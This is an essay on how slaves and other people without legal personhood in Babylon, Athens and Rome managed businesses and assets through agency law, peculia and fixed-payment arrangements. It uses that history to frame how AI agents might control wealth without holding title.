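# How agents without legal personhood have controlled wealth and commerce, and what this implies for AI

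## What legal personhood gives, and how control can exist without it

A legal person is a being or organization that the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name. Nearly every human being is one today, and so is every company. For most of recorded history, many people were not legal persons, or were only in part. The law treated slaves as property, and it let many sons, wives and monks own little or nothing. Some of these people still ran shops, banks and estates, handled large sums and made contracts that bound others. They could do so because a legal person, such as an owner, a trustee or a company, backed them. The subject has become practical again because of AI agents, which are not legal persons either. These are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps, such as buying and selling, with little human direction.

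In the 30s AD, in the Italian port of Puteoli, a dealer in grain and pulses named Gaius Novius Eunus borrowed 10,000 sesterces from a slave, Hesicus. Hesicus made the loan on behalf of his owner, a freedman of the emperor Tiberius, who was away. Pelloso (2018), in *Serviles personae in Roman Law*, follows the business through the surviving tablets. A few days later Hesicus lent Eunus another 3,000 sesterces and took Alexandrian wheat as security. He then took over the lease of the warehouse space where the wheat was stored, in a contract with another slave. More than a year later he was still collecting the balance, with interest. Throughout, Hesicus had no property that a Roman court would have recognised as his own.

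There were others like him. Musicus Scurranus, a slave of Tiberius, was a financial officer of the Gallic treasury in the province of Lyon. When he died, sixteen of his under-slaves put up a memorial to him in Rome, among them a commercial agent, a treasurer, three secretaries, a physician and two cooks. In London, a slave named Vegetus, whose owner Montanus was himself a slave of the emperor, bought a girl named Fortunata. The Museum of London dates the deed of sale to AD 80–120 and gives the price as 600 denarii, about two years' pay for a legionary.

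Enslaved people such as Fortunata were human beings, and the laws that made them property wronged them, however much money some of them handled. Roman jurists wrote that slavery was "contrary to nature" but continued to enforce it. Under one Roman statute, anyone who unlawfully killed a slave owed the owner compensation on the same terms as for a four-footed animal. Tippett (2021) writes in *Enslaved Agents* that the system in the American South gave slaveholders all the proceeds of an enslaved person's labour, talent and expertise. Enslaved people and AI systems can be compared only in terms of the legal devices involved. The comparison implies nothing about moral worth, and Chesterman (2026) warns in *From Slaves to Synths?* that equating AI with oppressed humans risks trivialising what the struggle for human rights achieved.

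### Persons, human and otherwise

Theorists disagree about what makes something a legal person. On the traditional view, anything that holds legal rights or duties, or has the capacity to hold them, is a person, and everything else is a thing. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, thinks this view fails to explain slavery. Courts in the American South treated slaves as property for most purposes, yet they also tried slaves for crimes and heard their appeals. Kurki instead treats personhood as a bundle of separate entitlements and burdens, including protection of life and body, the ability to own property, the ability to be a party to a contract, access to the courts, freedom from being owned, and responsibility for one's wrongs. A being can have some of these without the others. This leaves the boundary of personhood vague, and critics of the theory would prefer a clear one. For questions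 about economic power, the bundle seems more useful, because property and contract matter most and lawmakers have often withheld those two.

Lawyers use "legal capacity" in two senses. In civil-law countries it usually means the status of being able to hold rights at all. In disability law it often means the power to make binding decisions about one's own affairs. Kurki calls these passive and active personhood. An infant has only passive personhood, so it can own a house and be a party to a lawsuit over it, but someone else has to act on its behalf.

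Being human has never guaranteed either kind. Besides slaves, the standard example is the married woman under coverture, the English common-law rule that merged most of her legal capacity into her husband's. Another is the Roman consul, the highest magistrate of the Republic, who could own nothing and sue no one if his father was alive and had not released him from paternal power. Pelloso uses the consul to argue that modern writers misread Rome when they describe slaves as simply lacking capacity, since Roman law sorted everyone by status and put many free adults in a similar position. This is right about property, and it matters here because it means a man could govern a state without being able to own anything. The comparison does not go much further, because slaves were bought and sold and could only hope for the independence that the consul could expect one day.

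Legal persons do not have to be human. Roman cities owned property and made contracts in their own name. Medieval monasteries could own property even though their monks could not, and Pope Innocent IV explained this by declaring such bodies to be fictional persons. Business companies later became legal persons too. More recently, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, and Chesterman also lists temples in India. States therefore grant personhood for reasons that range from moral conviction to commercial convenience.

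### Title and control

Title is ownership that a court will recognise and enforce. Control is the practical power to decide how an asset is used, whoever has title. The same person usually has both, so the difference is easy to miss.

Suppose a six-year-old girl inherits a bakery. She holds the legal title, so if her guardian goes bankrupt, his creditors cannot take the ovens. But the guardian sets the price of bread, hires the bakers and signs for the flour. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, Means (1931) used the case of a child who owns a business to argue that ownership has two parts, a stake in how the enterprise does and power over what it does, and that different people can hold them.

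The next year, in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (Berle and Means 1932), he and Adolf Berle applied the point to big business. They wrote that a person who puts money into a modern corporation surrenders it to those who control the corporation and may become a mere recipient of "the wages of capital". The company has title to the factories, the shareholders own the shares, and the managers, who may own very little of either, decide what the factories make. Control without title therefore exists beyond slave societies, and a large part of the modern economy depends on it.

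The guardian's control of the bakery does not make its wealth his. He cannot lawfully sell the bakery and keep the money, but as long as he makes its decisions, the bakers and the flour merchant have to deal with him.

### Agency in law and in economics

The word "agency" has two technical meanings, and both bear on how someone comes to decide about another's property.

In law, agency is a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control, and the principal agrees to this. The agent must be loyal to the principal, stay within the authority given, pass on information and keep the principal's property separate. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that agency also involves a third party, the outsider who deals with the agent and needs to know whether the principal will have to perform the contract.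 That depends on the agent's authority, which courts judge by what the principal actually permitted and by what the outsider could reasonably infer from past dealings, the custom of the trade and the agent's position. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, gave the example of a tavern waiter who sells bad wine. By letting the waiter pour and sell wine at all, the master had in effect given a general command, even though he never ordered the waiter to sell the bad wine to that customer.

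An agent does not need legal capacity to act for a principal. The English barrister William Paley wrote in an 1811 treatise that people who could not act for themselves, such as children and married women, could still act for others. The American jurist Joseph Story agreed in 1839 and added outlaws and the excommunicated. The reasoning is that if the law treats the deal as the principal's own act, only the principal needs the capacity to make it.

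Agency law rests on the agent's consent, and the scholar Anthony Chase objected that a slave was in no position to refuse. Tippett, working from about 85 cases, found that Southern courts generally accepted enslaved people as business agents anyway, because enforcing their deals tended to protect slaveholders. This suggests that judges would overlook the conceptual difficulty when owners had enough to gain from an agent without rights.

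Economists start from the principal's worry instead. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as one in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and hands over some power to decide. The agent has aims of his own, so he will not always choose as the principal would. Usually he also knows things that the principal does not, which makes his choices hard to check. The resulting loss has three parts:

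agency cost = monitoring by the principal + bonding by the agent + residual loss

Monitoring covers audits, budgets and rules. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour, and the residual loss is what the agent's choices still cost the principal despite both. Suppose a shop would earn 100 a year before monitoring and bonding expenses if the manager chose exactly as the owner wished. The owner spends 5 on audits and the manager spends 3 on a guarantee against theft, but the shop still earns only 90 before those expenses because the manager buys from a friend. The residual loss is 10, so the agency cost is 5 + 3 + 10 = 18.

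Jensen and Meckling framed the agency problem in terms of contracts, which slaves did not have with their owners, but they also thought it exists in all cooperative efforts. They remarked in passing that because monitoring and bonding cost money, a manager ends up in control of some resources that he can use to satisfy his own preferences. The owner's agency problem is, to a large extent, the same thing as the agent's freedom of action. The agent has this freedom whenever close monitoring is expensive, even if no court grants it.

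### Routes to control without title

An agent who cannot own anything can still come to control assets in three main ways.

In the simplest form of control without personhood, an agent has authority to make contracts that bind its owner. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, gives the modern example of investment banks that use AI traders. The software makes most trades with no human involved, at a pace no human could match. Each trade is still made in the bank's name, and the bank is strictly liable for it. The agent controls only what its owner has authorized it to control, and the owner can end that control by withdrawing the authority.

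An owner can also set aside money, stock or a whole shop and let the agent manage it as a going concern, while keeping the title. The classic case is the Roman peculium, a fund that an owner let a slave manage. Such a fund gives the agent more than bare authority because profits can accumulate in it, and the agent can trade with them again.

Someone else can also hold property for the agent's benefit through a trust, in which one person holds title and must use the property for another. The beneficiary need not be human. Some American states let people leave money in trust for a pet, and Kurki thinks one could argue that such a pet already owns property, though it makes no decisions about it. A trust guarantees benefit, but it gives the beneficiary control only if the trustee does what the beneficiary asks. It is therefore far more useful to a beneficiary who can give instructions and has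 some power over the trustee.

People can combine these routes, most easily through a company. Kurki imagines a slave who acts as director of a company that her master owns. The company is a legal person and she decides what it does, but Kurki argues that this does not make her a legal person, because her master can end the arrangement at any time. If she gained complete and irrevocable control of the company, he thinks she would be a legal person, though a very odd one, who could sign contracts under the company's name but could not marry.

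### Five questions for any regime

Kurki's two directors differ in whether anyone can dismiss them, and asking whether an agent has rights doesn't reveal that difference. He sorts arrangements for AI along two scales: how separate the agent's assets and debts are from the owner's, and how independently the agent can act. Breaking these scales into simpler questions helps in comparing societies as different as Athens and the American South.

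1. Who has title to the assets?
2. Who decides, from day to day, what happens to them?
3. Who pays the debts, and is there a limit?
4. Who can take the assets back?
5. Can the agent ever leave with them?

These questions are easy to answer for the bank's trading software. The bank has title, is liable without limit, and can switch the software off. The software makes the decisions but can never leave with anything. Similarly, Hesicus's owner had title and could take everything back, and Hesicus made the decisions, at least while his owner was away. Unlike the software, however, a slave could leave with something, because an owner could free him. Pelloso notes that many freed slaves prospered and often became slave-owners themselves.

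Law and practice probably differ most on the fourth question. An owner may have an unlimited right to take the assets back but not use it, because he does not know what the agent is doing or because taking them back would end the income. Such a right limits the agent much less than its legal terms suggest.

A law that denied AI systems the right to own property and make contracts would not keep them out of commerce. Chesterman points out that electronic agents already conclude trades for their users, and that statutes such as the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act make those deals valid without treating any machine as a person. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user would own all the money throughout, but the agent could choose what to sell, at what price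 and through whom. Some people in the dispute over AI rights expect a ban on AI ownership to keep economic power in human hands. Whether it would do so depends on how much of that power comes with legal title and how much goes to whoever makes the decisions.

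## Slaves in Babylonian and Athenian business

In Babylonia between the seventh and fifth centuries BC, some owners let a slave work independently in return for a fixed periodic payment, the mandattu. The slave found his own customers and kept whatever he earned above the payment. These slaves could lend silver, lease property and hold other slaves, and some had their own seals, which served as signatures on clay tablets. Their owners still had title to them and could sell them.

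A fixed payment solves much of the owner's agency problem, because he only needs to check that the silver has arrived and can ignore what the slave charges or whom he lends to. The slave gains from every shekel he earns beyond the payment, at least while the owner leaves the arrangement alone. A tablet from 538 BC (BM 30428 in the NaBuCCo database) records the sale of a slave for 51 shekels of silver. At an illustrative payment of 10 shekels a year, an owner would have recovered that price in a little over five years.

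The tablet comes from the archive of the Egibi family of Babylon. *Babylonian Entrepreneurs* (Waerzeggers 2021) describes the archive, which has some 1,700 tablets and spans five generations. The Egibis made their first fortune by shipping food from the fields to the markets, temples and palaces of Babylon, and later went into tax collection and farm management, though older books call them bankers. One head of the family travelled to Iran at least nine times in the first fifteen years of Persian rule, and it would have been natural to leave part of the business to slaves who knew it while he was away. Arshama, the Persian governor of Egypt, had estates near the Babylonian city of Nippur, and absent landowners like him relied on bailiffs, slaves and local businessmen.

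Enough evidence survives about one Egibi slave, Dayan-bel-usur, for the historian Muhammad Dandamaev to have written an article about him, *The Condition of Slaves in Late Babylonia* (Dandamaev 1969). *The Economic and Legal Character of the Slaves' Peculium* (Dandamaev 1972) uses the Roman word "peculium" for the funds that Babylonian slaves managed. In both places a slave traded with assets that his owner could claim, but Babylonian courts may not have had Rome's rules about who could collect from such a fund.

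### Fixed payments at Athens

Lewis (2011), in *Greek Slavery in a Near Eastern Context*, argues that the legal features of owning a slave were fundamentally similar in Greece and the Near East, although many historians once thought that Greek slavery differed in kind. In business, Athenian owners of the fourth century BC made the same bargain as Babylonian owners and called the payment *apophora*.

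Edward Cohen's *Overcoming Legal Incapacities at Athens* collects cases of slaves in Athenian business. In one workshop of nine or ten slave leather-workers, the leader paid the owner three obols a day for himself and two for each of the others, and kept the rest of the takings. With ten men, the owner received 21 obols, or three and a half drachmas, a day. High-status Athenian men despised trade, which left openings for slaves. One Athenian writer complained that some slaves lived magnificently. Cohen thinks they were probably a small minority. Most slaves worked under orders, often in harsh conditions.

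Owners had a defensive reason to agree to such terms, because a slave who kept the books could do serious damage. Moschion is said to have enriched himself because he knew everything about his owner Comon's household affairs, and a bank slave named Cittus supposedly took 36,000 drachmas for himself and his confederates. Both stories come from lawsuits, so the details may be false, but the speakers evidently expected jurors to believe them.

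Cohen places the independent slaves in a class that Demosthenes, when discussing crews for the navy, called "those living apart." It is doubtful that the phrase meant slaves. Lewis and Canevaro, in *Khoris oikountes and the obligations of freedmen*, take it to mean freed slaves who owed no further duties to their former owners, while Sosin (2015), in *"Those who live apart" were Mercenaries*, thinks it meant hired soldiers. If either view is right, the phrase is not a name for the independent slaves, and historians may have less reason to think there were many of them. The leather-workers were slaves whatever the phrase meant.

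### The perfumer's debts

When a slave ran a shop largely on his own, it was unclear who would pay if the shop failed. The best evidence is a lawsuit from about 330–324 BC over a perfume shop that a slave named Midas ran with his two sons.

An Athenian farmer named Epicrates set out to buy the freedom of one of the sons. The owner, an Egyptian resident named Athenogenes, would release the three only together, for 40 minae. In *Against Athenogenes* (Hypereides 1954, in J. O. Burtt's translation), the speech that the orator Hypereides wrote for him, Epicrates says Athenogenes then suggested that he buy the three outright and free them later, when they would be doubly grateful. Epicrates would also take over the shop's debts, which Athenogenes described as a trifling sum that the stock of oil and myrrh would easily cover.

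Epicrates could lose at most 40 minae under the first plan, but under the second his potential loss was unlimited. The contract listed some small debts for scented oil and a loan with three instalments left to pay, and then added "any debt which Midas may owe to any other person." Epicrates later said he had hardly listened when Athenogenes read the contract out. Within three months, creditors had declared debts of about five talents (300 minae), seven and a half times the price of the three slaves.

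Much of the argument was about who should have known of the debts. Athenogenes's side survives only in Epicrates's account, in which he said that an agreement was binding, that he did not know what debts Epicrates meant, and that he had told Epicrates to leave Midas with him. Epicrates answered that Athenogenes came from a family of perfume sellers, owned three shops, sat in the market every day and received accounts every month. He argued that if such a man knew of the debts, he had broken the law against lying in the market. If Athenogenes did not know, Epicrates continued, he could not have disclosed them, and a buyer did not owe debts that the seller had never told him about.

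The second half of this dilemma is weak, because a clause about any other debt is meant to settle who bears the unknown ones. Epicrates also appealed to a rule that a buyer could return a slave if the seller had concealed a physical defect, and to a law of Solon, the early Athenian lawgiver, that made whoever owned a slave at the time of an offence liable for it. According to Epicrates, Solon reasoned that the owner also enjoys what the slave earns. That is a good principle, but borrowing money is not an offence. We don't know how the jury voted.

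Lenders had put about five talents into the shop because Midas, a slave, asked them to, whether or not Athenogenes knew about the debts. If Athenogenes was telling the truth when he said he did not, Midas had borrowed far more than his own price while reporting every month to an owner who was an expert in the same trade. Otherwise, both men knew the figures and the buyer did not.

Historians disagree about what would have happened without the contract. Alberto Maffi, arguing from Roman law, held that only the master owed the debts of a slave's business and that they passed to the new master when the slave was sold. Cohen, in *Juridical Implications of Athenian Slaves' Commercial Activity*, replies that the debts were Midas's own. The speech repeatedly describes Midas as the debtor, and Athenogenes would not have needed the clause if a sale transferred the debts automatically. Mario Talamanca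 also asked who would lend to a slave's shop if the master could escape the debt by selling the slave to a pauper.

The last two points are strong evidence against automatic transfer. The wording is weaker evidence, since people say that a shop owes money without meaning that a court could make the shop pay. No Athenian statute on a slave's business debts survives, and Cohen accepts that a master could sometimes be liable, for instance if lenders had relied on what he told them. So an Athenian lender probably either took security over the stock or guessed how a jury would decide. Roman magistrates later addressed this problem with general rules.

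### Whether a slave could go to court

A creditor could enforce a debt that a slave owed in his own name only if a court would hear the case. Athenian courts generally admitted only citizens as parties, and slaves could rarely give evidence except under torture. Historians have long accepted one exception, for suits about sea trade, in which the parties' status did not matter, and Cohen cites his opponent Maffi among those who accept it. The clearest example is Lampis, whom Cohen identifies as a slave. He owned and ran a merchant ship, lent 1,000 drachmas to a customer and gave a deposition in the arbitration of a dispute over another loan.

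Cohen would extend the exception to banking and mining, but his critics disagree. The main source is a speech about a silver workshop. While a lender named Nicobulus was abroad, his slave Antigenes took over the workshop of a borrower, Pantaenetus, who later sued Nicobulus. Nicobulus replied that Pantaenetus should have sued the slave. The French historian Louis Gernet concluded that a master answered for what his slave did on orders, and the slave for what he did on his own account. Maffi thinks the speech confirms that slaves could not take part in such cases on their own behalf, and Stephen Todd holds that a slave could be neither plaintiff nor defendant.

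In another case, a plaintiff presented evidence that the defendant, Pancleon, who worked in a cloth-cleaner's shop, was a slave. Cohen argues that this would have defeated the plaintiff's own suit if slaves could not be sued, but Todd doubts that the plaintiff wanted to continue the case.

Cohen's reading of both speeches is the more natural one, but they are weak evidence for a general rule. A man who tells the court that his opponent should have sued somebody else has an obvious motive to say so. His remark suggests that a suit against a slave sounded possible to a jury, but not that anyone ever won one. The exception for sea trade looks fairly secure, but the rest remains open, and Cohen himself says that little is certain about banking cases.

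Businessmen without full rights could act through a citizen instead of waiting for the courts to settle this. Cohen notes that the banker Pasion, a former slave who was not yet a citizen, had a citizen named Archestratus provide a bond of seven talents for one of Pasion's clients. The court accepted the arrangement.

### Pasion and Phormion

Pasion had been the slave of two bankers, Antisthenes and Archestratus. They came to trust him and freed him, and he eventually became the owner of the bank and an Athenian citizen. He in turn bought a foreign slave named Phormion, taught him to read and write, and trained him in banking. Our knowledge of their affairs comes mostly from two opposing speeches. *For Phormio* (Demosthenes 1936, in A. T. Murray's translation) defends Phormion, while in *Against Stephanus 1* (Demosthenes 1939) Pasion's elder son Apollodorus attacks Phormion and his witnesses.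 Apollodorus complained that Phormion would have learned cooking and never become rich if a cook had bought him.

The training gave Phormion free access to the accounts. Cohen describes an occasion when Pasion ordered a payment of 1,750 drachmas for a prominent borrower, and Phormion counted out the coins and recorded the payment's purpose and recipient. Cohen also finds that Phormion belonged to a sea-trading partnership while he was still a slave.

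After freeing Phormion, Pasion leased him the bank and a shield factory. FHW, a Greek cultural foundation, dates the lease to shortly before Pasion's death in 370 or 369 BC. According to Demosthenes, Pasion then had about 20 talents in real estate and more than 50 talents out on loan, including 11 from bank deposits. Pasion had lent those 11 talents against land and lodging-houses, and Phormion could not collect on such loans because he was not yet a citizen. So Pasion acted as intermediary for his former slave, keeping the loans in his own name and recording that he owed the bank 11 talents. Apollodorus claimed instead that Phormion had stolen the money.

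The rent was 160 minae a year, 100 for the bank and 60 for the factory. Apollodorus said that the lease also barred Phormion from banking on his own account unless Pasion's sons agreed. The copy of the lease inserted in the speech is very probably spurious, according to the editor of the text on Perseus, an online library of classics, and Apollodorus called the lease itself a forgery. But he built an argument on the clause, so the jury had probably heard something like it. Cohen reads the clause as a sign that Pasion feared losing customers to his former slave. This seems right, and it means that Pasion saw a need to guard against Phormion's knowledge even after trusting him with everything else.

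In his will, Pasion also gave his widow, Archippe, to Phormion in marriage, with a dowry of more than three talents, and Phormion became guardian of the younger son. The defence speaker named other bankers who had married their wives to former slaves, and said that Pasion saw a family tie as the only protection for his business. Pasion's elder son, Apollodorus, was already a grown man, but Pasion left control of the leases to Phormion.

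The lease lasted eight years and brought each son 80 minae a year, or 10 talents and 40 minae in all. The speaker said that other bankers, who paid no rent, failed in these years, while Phormion saved the bank. Apollodorus eventually sued Phormion for 20 talents, lost, and had to pay a penalty of one-sixth of his claim. By then Phormion owned ships and was an Athenian citizen. Much of his wealth was still depositors' money, as the translator of Demosthenes points out, and a heavy judgment could have started a run on the bank. The speaker told Apollodorus that "for money-making the best capital of all is trustworthiness", which was close to literally true for a banker who held so much of other people's money.

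After Phormion, the brothers leased the bank for ten years to four men, Xenon, Euphraeus, Euphron and Callistratus. Cohen argues that all four were slaves throughout the lease and that the brothers freed them at the end because they were pleased with the results. Todd translates the phrase Cohen relies on as a release from legal claims, which would leave open whether the men had ever been slaves. Cohen answers that it is the standard Greek formula for freeing a slave, and his reading seems stronger. He also thinks the lease protected the brothers, since creditors of the new business could claim the bank's assets but not the brothers' other property. His evidence is that the rent did not rise when slaves replaced a free tenant, although it should have risen if slave tenants exposed the owners to more risk. He puts that rent at a talent a year. The translator of Demosthenes takes the talent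 to be Apollodorus's income from the factory, which fits better with the defence speaker's statement that the bank's new tenants paid the same sum as before.

If Cohen is right about their status, slaves ran the largest bank in Athens for a decade and kept what it earned above the rent. They then received their freedom. Pasion and Phormion made their great fortunes after they were freed, when no owner could take back their earnings and they could become citizens and lend on land in their own names.

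## How a Roman slave could bind an owner

An Athenian lender could not be sure who owed the debts of a slave's shop. Rome's older civil law settled this against lenders. Whatever a slave acquired belonged to the owner, but nothing the slave promised bound the owner. The jurists' maxim was that slaves can make their owner's position better but not worse.

Suppose a slave bought wheat for 1,000 sesterces and promised to pay in a month. Once the seller handed over the wheat on credit, it belonged to the slave's owner. If the slave didn't pay, the seller could sue neither the slave, because slaves could not be parties to a lawsuit, nor the owner, who had made no contract with the seller. A sensible seller would therefore have asked for cash. Richard Gamauf points out in a chapter of *The Position of Roman Slaves* (Schermaier 2023) that this hurt owners too, because even a slave who was good at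 business could not get credit, and the owner had to make the important deals in person.

If a slave stole or broke something, the owner had to pay the damages or hand over the slave, so he could never lose more than the slave was worth. But creditors on a slave's contract could not sue the owner until the praetors, the magistrates in charge of the civil courts, began to allow it. Gamauf dates the new claims to between the third and first centuries BC and thinks the praetors were responding to a steep rise in business done by slaves. Several of the claims depended on the slave's peculium.

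### What a peculium was

Slaves had peculia long before any court dealt with peculia. For most slaves, a peculium meant better food and clothing, and perhaps some animals to raise. Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century AD, explained the word as "little money", but in lawsuits he and others used a definition from Tubero, a jurist of the first century BC. Tubero defined a peculium as what a slave keeps, with the owner's permission, in an account separate from the owner's, minus whatever the slave owes the owner.

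The fund could hold cash, trading stock, livestock, land, other slaves and customers' unpaid debts. It could come from the owner, the slave's own savings and gifts from outsiders. The food and clothes a slave needed to live did not count. If they had, an owner who fed his slaves well would have increased what he might have to pay their creditors.

Paul, another jurist of Ulpian's time, required an owner who wanted to create a peculium to hand the goods over to the slave, or to treat them as handed over if the slave already had them. Deciding to create one was not enough. *Callistus' Case* (Zwalve 2002) compares this with the modern law of trusts, in which a person who means to give property away but never completes the transfer has usually created nothing. Ulpian thought the owner did not need to make a formal grant, as long as he had not taken away what the slave had. Paul held that the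 owner's wish alone was enough to end a peculium immediately.

A slave whose owner merely tolerated his peculium did not have full power to dispose of its assets. He needed a further grant, *libera administratio* (free administration), to sell them or hand them over in payment without asking each time. Even then, he could not normally make gifts to outsiders. The jurist Julian said that a father who gave his son free administration had not given him permission to waste the fund. A runaway slave lost the power to dispose of assets but still acquired things for his owner.

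The owner often did not know what was in the fund. A Roman ordinarily had to intend to possess a thing in order to possess it, but a slave's owner possessed whatever the slave acquired for the peculium, even if he did not know about it. The jurist Papinian called this an exception made for convenience, because otherwise owners would have had to keep asking what their slaves had bought and how. The jurists probably would not have wanted such a rule unless many owners had stopped asking.

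A slave could also hope to keep his peculium when he was freed. According to Zwalve, he kept it if his owner freed him during the owner's lifetime and did not expressly withhold it. Many slaves paid for their freedom out of their peculium. Legally, that money already belonged to the owner, and Ulpian admitted that people who spoke of a slave buying himself with his own coins were overlooking the law. Even so, under the emperors, a slave who had agreed a price and offered it could complain to the city prefect or the provincial governor if the owner refused to free him.

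Being freed could also create legal problems. One freed slave lost a large part of the debts that customers had owed to his peculium because his former owner had never formally transferred them to him. The owner had written a letter saying that he should have them, but the jurist Scaevola held that the letter was not enough.

### Slaves of slaves, and debts that no one could sue for

A peculium might include other slaves, called *vicarii*, or underslaves, such as Vegetus in London and the staff of Musicus Scurranus. Legally they all belonged to the owner at the top, but for everyday purposes they belonged to the slave whose peculium included them. They could also have peculia of their own.

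Accounts became difficult when a slave, say Stichus, had an underslave, Pamphilus, with a fund of his own. Ulpian held that Pamphilus's fund counted as part of Stichus's, so the owner could recover what Stichus owed him from either. But he could recover what Pamphilus owed him only from Pamphilus's fund. If Pamphilus owed the owner 3,000 and had 2,000, the owner could not take the missing 1,000 from the rest of Stichus's fund.

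The jurist Africanus discussed an exception, in which the owner had defended a lawsuit over a wrong Pamphilus committed, lost and paid. If Pamphilus's fund could not cover the payment, the owner could take the rest from Stichus's fund, but only up to the value of Pamphilus himself. Stichus's loss from his underslave's wrongdoing therefore had the same kind of limit as an ordinary owner's.

An owner and his slave could not sue each other over debts inside the household. Gaius, in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a textbook from about AD 161, says that no obligation is possible between an owner and a slave in his power. Ulpian conceded that a slave "can not really owe or be owed anything" and that jurists used the language of debt loosely, to describe the facts rather than a legal obligation.

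Debts between an owner and his slave affected how much outside creditors could collect from the peculium. If an owner lent his slave 3,000 to buy stock, that sum was deducted from the peculium before outside creditors could collect. If the owner owed the slave money, or a fellow slave had stolen from the slave, the peculium increased. Owners therefore had a motive to invent debts owed to them. The second-century jurist Pomponius required a real transaction behind each debt. He gave the example of an owner who writes in his books that he owes his slave money he never borrowed. That entry had no effect, and the same rule applied to debts the slave supposedly owed the owner.

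### The praetor's six claims

The main sources for the new claims are Gaius (book 4, sections 69 to 74) and books 14 and 15 of the Digest, a collection of extracts from the jurists that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. The basic edict opens "Whatever business is transacted with him who is under the control of another" (*The Digest or Pandects*, trans. Scott, 1932). The edict covered sons as well as slaves, because a grown man with a living father usually owned nothing either.

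The praetor sent cases to a judge with a written instruction, the formula, which said what the claimant had to prove and whom to condemn if he proved it. The new formulas named the slave in the claim and the owner in the order to pay. For the unpaid wheat, the judge had to decide whether the slave would have owed 1,000 if he had been free and, if so, order the owner to pay. The praetor thus made slaves' contracts enforceable without recognizing that slaves had the legal capacity to make them.

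**On the owner's order (*quod iussu*).** If the owner told an outsider to deal with the slave, the owner owed the whole of any resulting debt. Gaius thought this fair because the outsider was relying on the owner's credit more than the slave's. An instruction given privately to the slave did not count.

**On a ship's captain (*exercitoria*).** Whoever ran a ship and took its daily profits was fully liable for what the captain borrowed or promised on the ship's account. The captain could be free, the operator's slave, or someone else's slave. Ulpian explained that a merchant can usually find out who a shopkeeper is before dealing with him, but because ships sail, he may not have time to ask about a captain.

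A captain could bind the owner only within the terms of his appointment. If his orders were to carry vegetables or hemp and he took on marble, he did not bind the owner. Lenders also had to take some care. A man who lent money for repairs did not have to show that the captain had spent it on the ship, but the ship must have needed repairs, and the loan could not be much larger than they required. Africanus gave the example of a careless lender who advances money for a sail on an island where nobody sells sails.

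Slaves could run ships themselves and appoint the captain. If the slave's owner had consented, the owner was liable in full. On land, however, an owner who consented to his slave's trading with a peculium was not liable for everything. Ulpian defended the difference by saying that shipping was of the greatest importance to the public.

**On a business manager (*institoria*).** Anyone who put a manager in charge of a shop or other business was also fully liable for debts arising from that business. The manager could be a man or a woman, free or slave, and Gaius remarked that many people put boys and girls in charge of shops. The jurists applied the rule to moneylenders, farmers, muleteers and travelling clothes sellers. In one of their cases, a baker regularly sent a slave out to sell bread. Customers paid the slave in advance for a daily delivery, and the bread stopped coming. The baker was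 liable if he had allowed people to pay that way.

An owner could limit the manager's powers or forbid dealings with him altogether, but he had to tell the public. Ulpian wanted a notice in front of the shop, written in Greek or Latin depending on the place, in letters people could read from the ground. If rain washed the notice off or somebody took it down, the owner was liable again.

The hardest cases arose when a slave had gone beyond his job for years and nobody had stopped him. Titianus Primus had appointed a slave to lend money and take pledges, but the slave also rented granaries and paid the debts of people who dealt in barley. When the slave ran away, a man with a claim from the barley business sued Titianus, who replied that he had never appointed the slave for anything of the kind. The prefect in charge of Rome's food supply decided against Titianus. On appeal Paul, an adviser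 to the emperor Severus, agreed with Titianus, but Severus upheld the decision because Titianus seemed to have put the slave in charge of all this business. Zwalve reads this as an early case of apparent authority, in which a principal who lets an agent carry on cannot later deny that the agent had power to act. That seems right, and it exposed an inattentive owner to considerably more risk than his instructions suggested.

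The claim on a share of the stock (*tributoria*) applied when a slave traded with his peculium and the owner knew. For Ulpian, it was enough that the owner knew and did not object, even if he did not approve. If the business failed, its stock and takings went to all the creditors, including the owner, in proportion to what each was owed. The owner made the division himself, and a creditor could sue him if he deliberately gave out too little.

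Only the trading assets were shared among the creditors, including the shop's tools and any slaves bought with the profits. If a slave had one shop in the Bucinum, a district of Rome, and another across the Tiber, Ulpian held that each shop's stock should be divided among that shop's own creditors, since they had given credit to the business more than to the man. A creditor who had taken the stock as a pledge was paid before the owner. Pomponius applied the same reasoning to underslaves. If an underslave was trading and only the slave above him knew, creditors could claim on the underslave's fund. The slave above lost his right to be paid first out of it, but the owner kept that right because he had not known about the trading.

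Under the action on the peculium (*de peculio*), creditors could claim up to the value of the whole peculium at the time of judgment, even if the owner had given no order, made no appointment and known nothing of the slave's dealings. The owner first deducted what the slave owed him and others in the household. The first creditor to obtain judgment was then paid all he was owed from the balance, and the next could claim only what remained.

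The owner could not escape this claim by forbidding people to deal with the slave, as he could with a manager. If the owner had dishonestly taken assets out of the fund, or let the slave squander it, the judge added the missing value back. The claim expired within a year of the slave's death, while the claims on captains and managers had no time limit.

Roman law also made buyers of slaves liable, settling a question the Athenian perfume case had left open. A Roman who bought a slave such as Midas could face claims for the slave's old debts, but only up to the value of the peculium, unless he had promised more in the contract of sale.

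**On the owner's benefit (*de in rem verso*).** The owner owed in full whatever the slave had spent on the owner's affairs, even if the peculium was empty. The standard cases were a slave who borrowed to pay his owner's creditors, to repair his owner's house or to buy grain for the other slaves. In Gaius's example, a slave borrows 10,000, pays 5,000 to someone the owner owes, and spends the rest on something else. The owner is liable for the first 5,000 in full, and for the other 5,000 only up to the value of the peculium. Creditors brought this claim and the claim on the peculium in a single action, and the judge considered the benefit first.

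An owner's benefit could be smaller than it looked. *Productive Investments in Agriculture* (Aubert 2009) examines a case from the first century BC in which an owner let a farm to his slave and gave him oxen. The oxen were not good enough, so the owner told the slave to sell them and buy others with the money. The slave sold them, bought new ones on credit, never paid for them, and went bankrupt. The seller of the new oxen sued the owner, who now had them.

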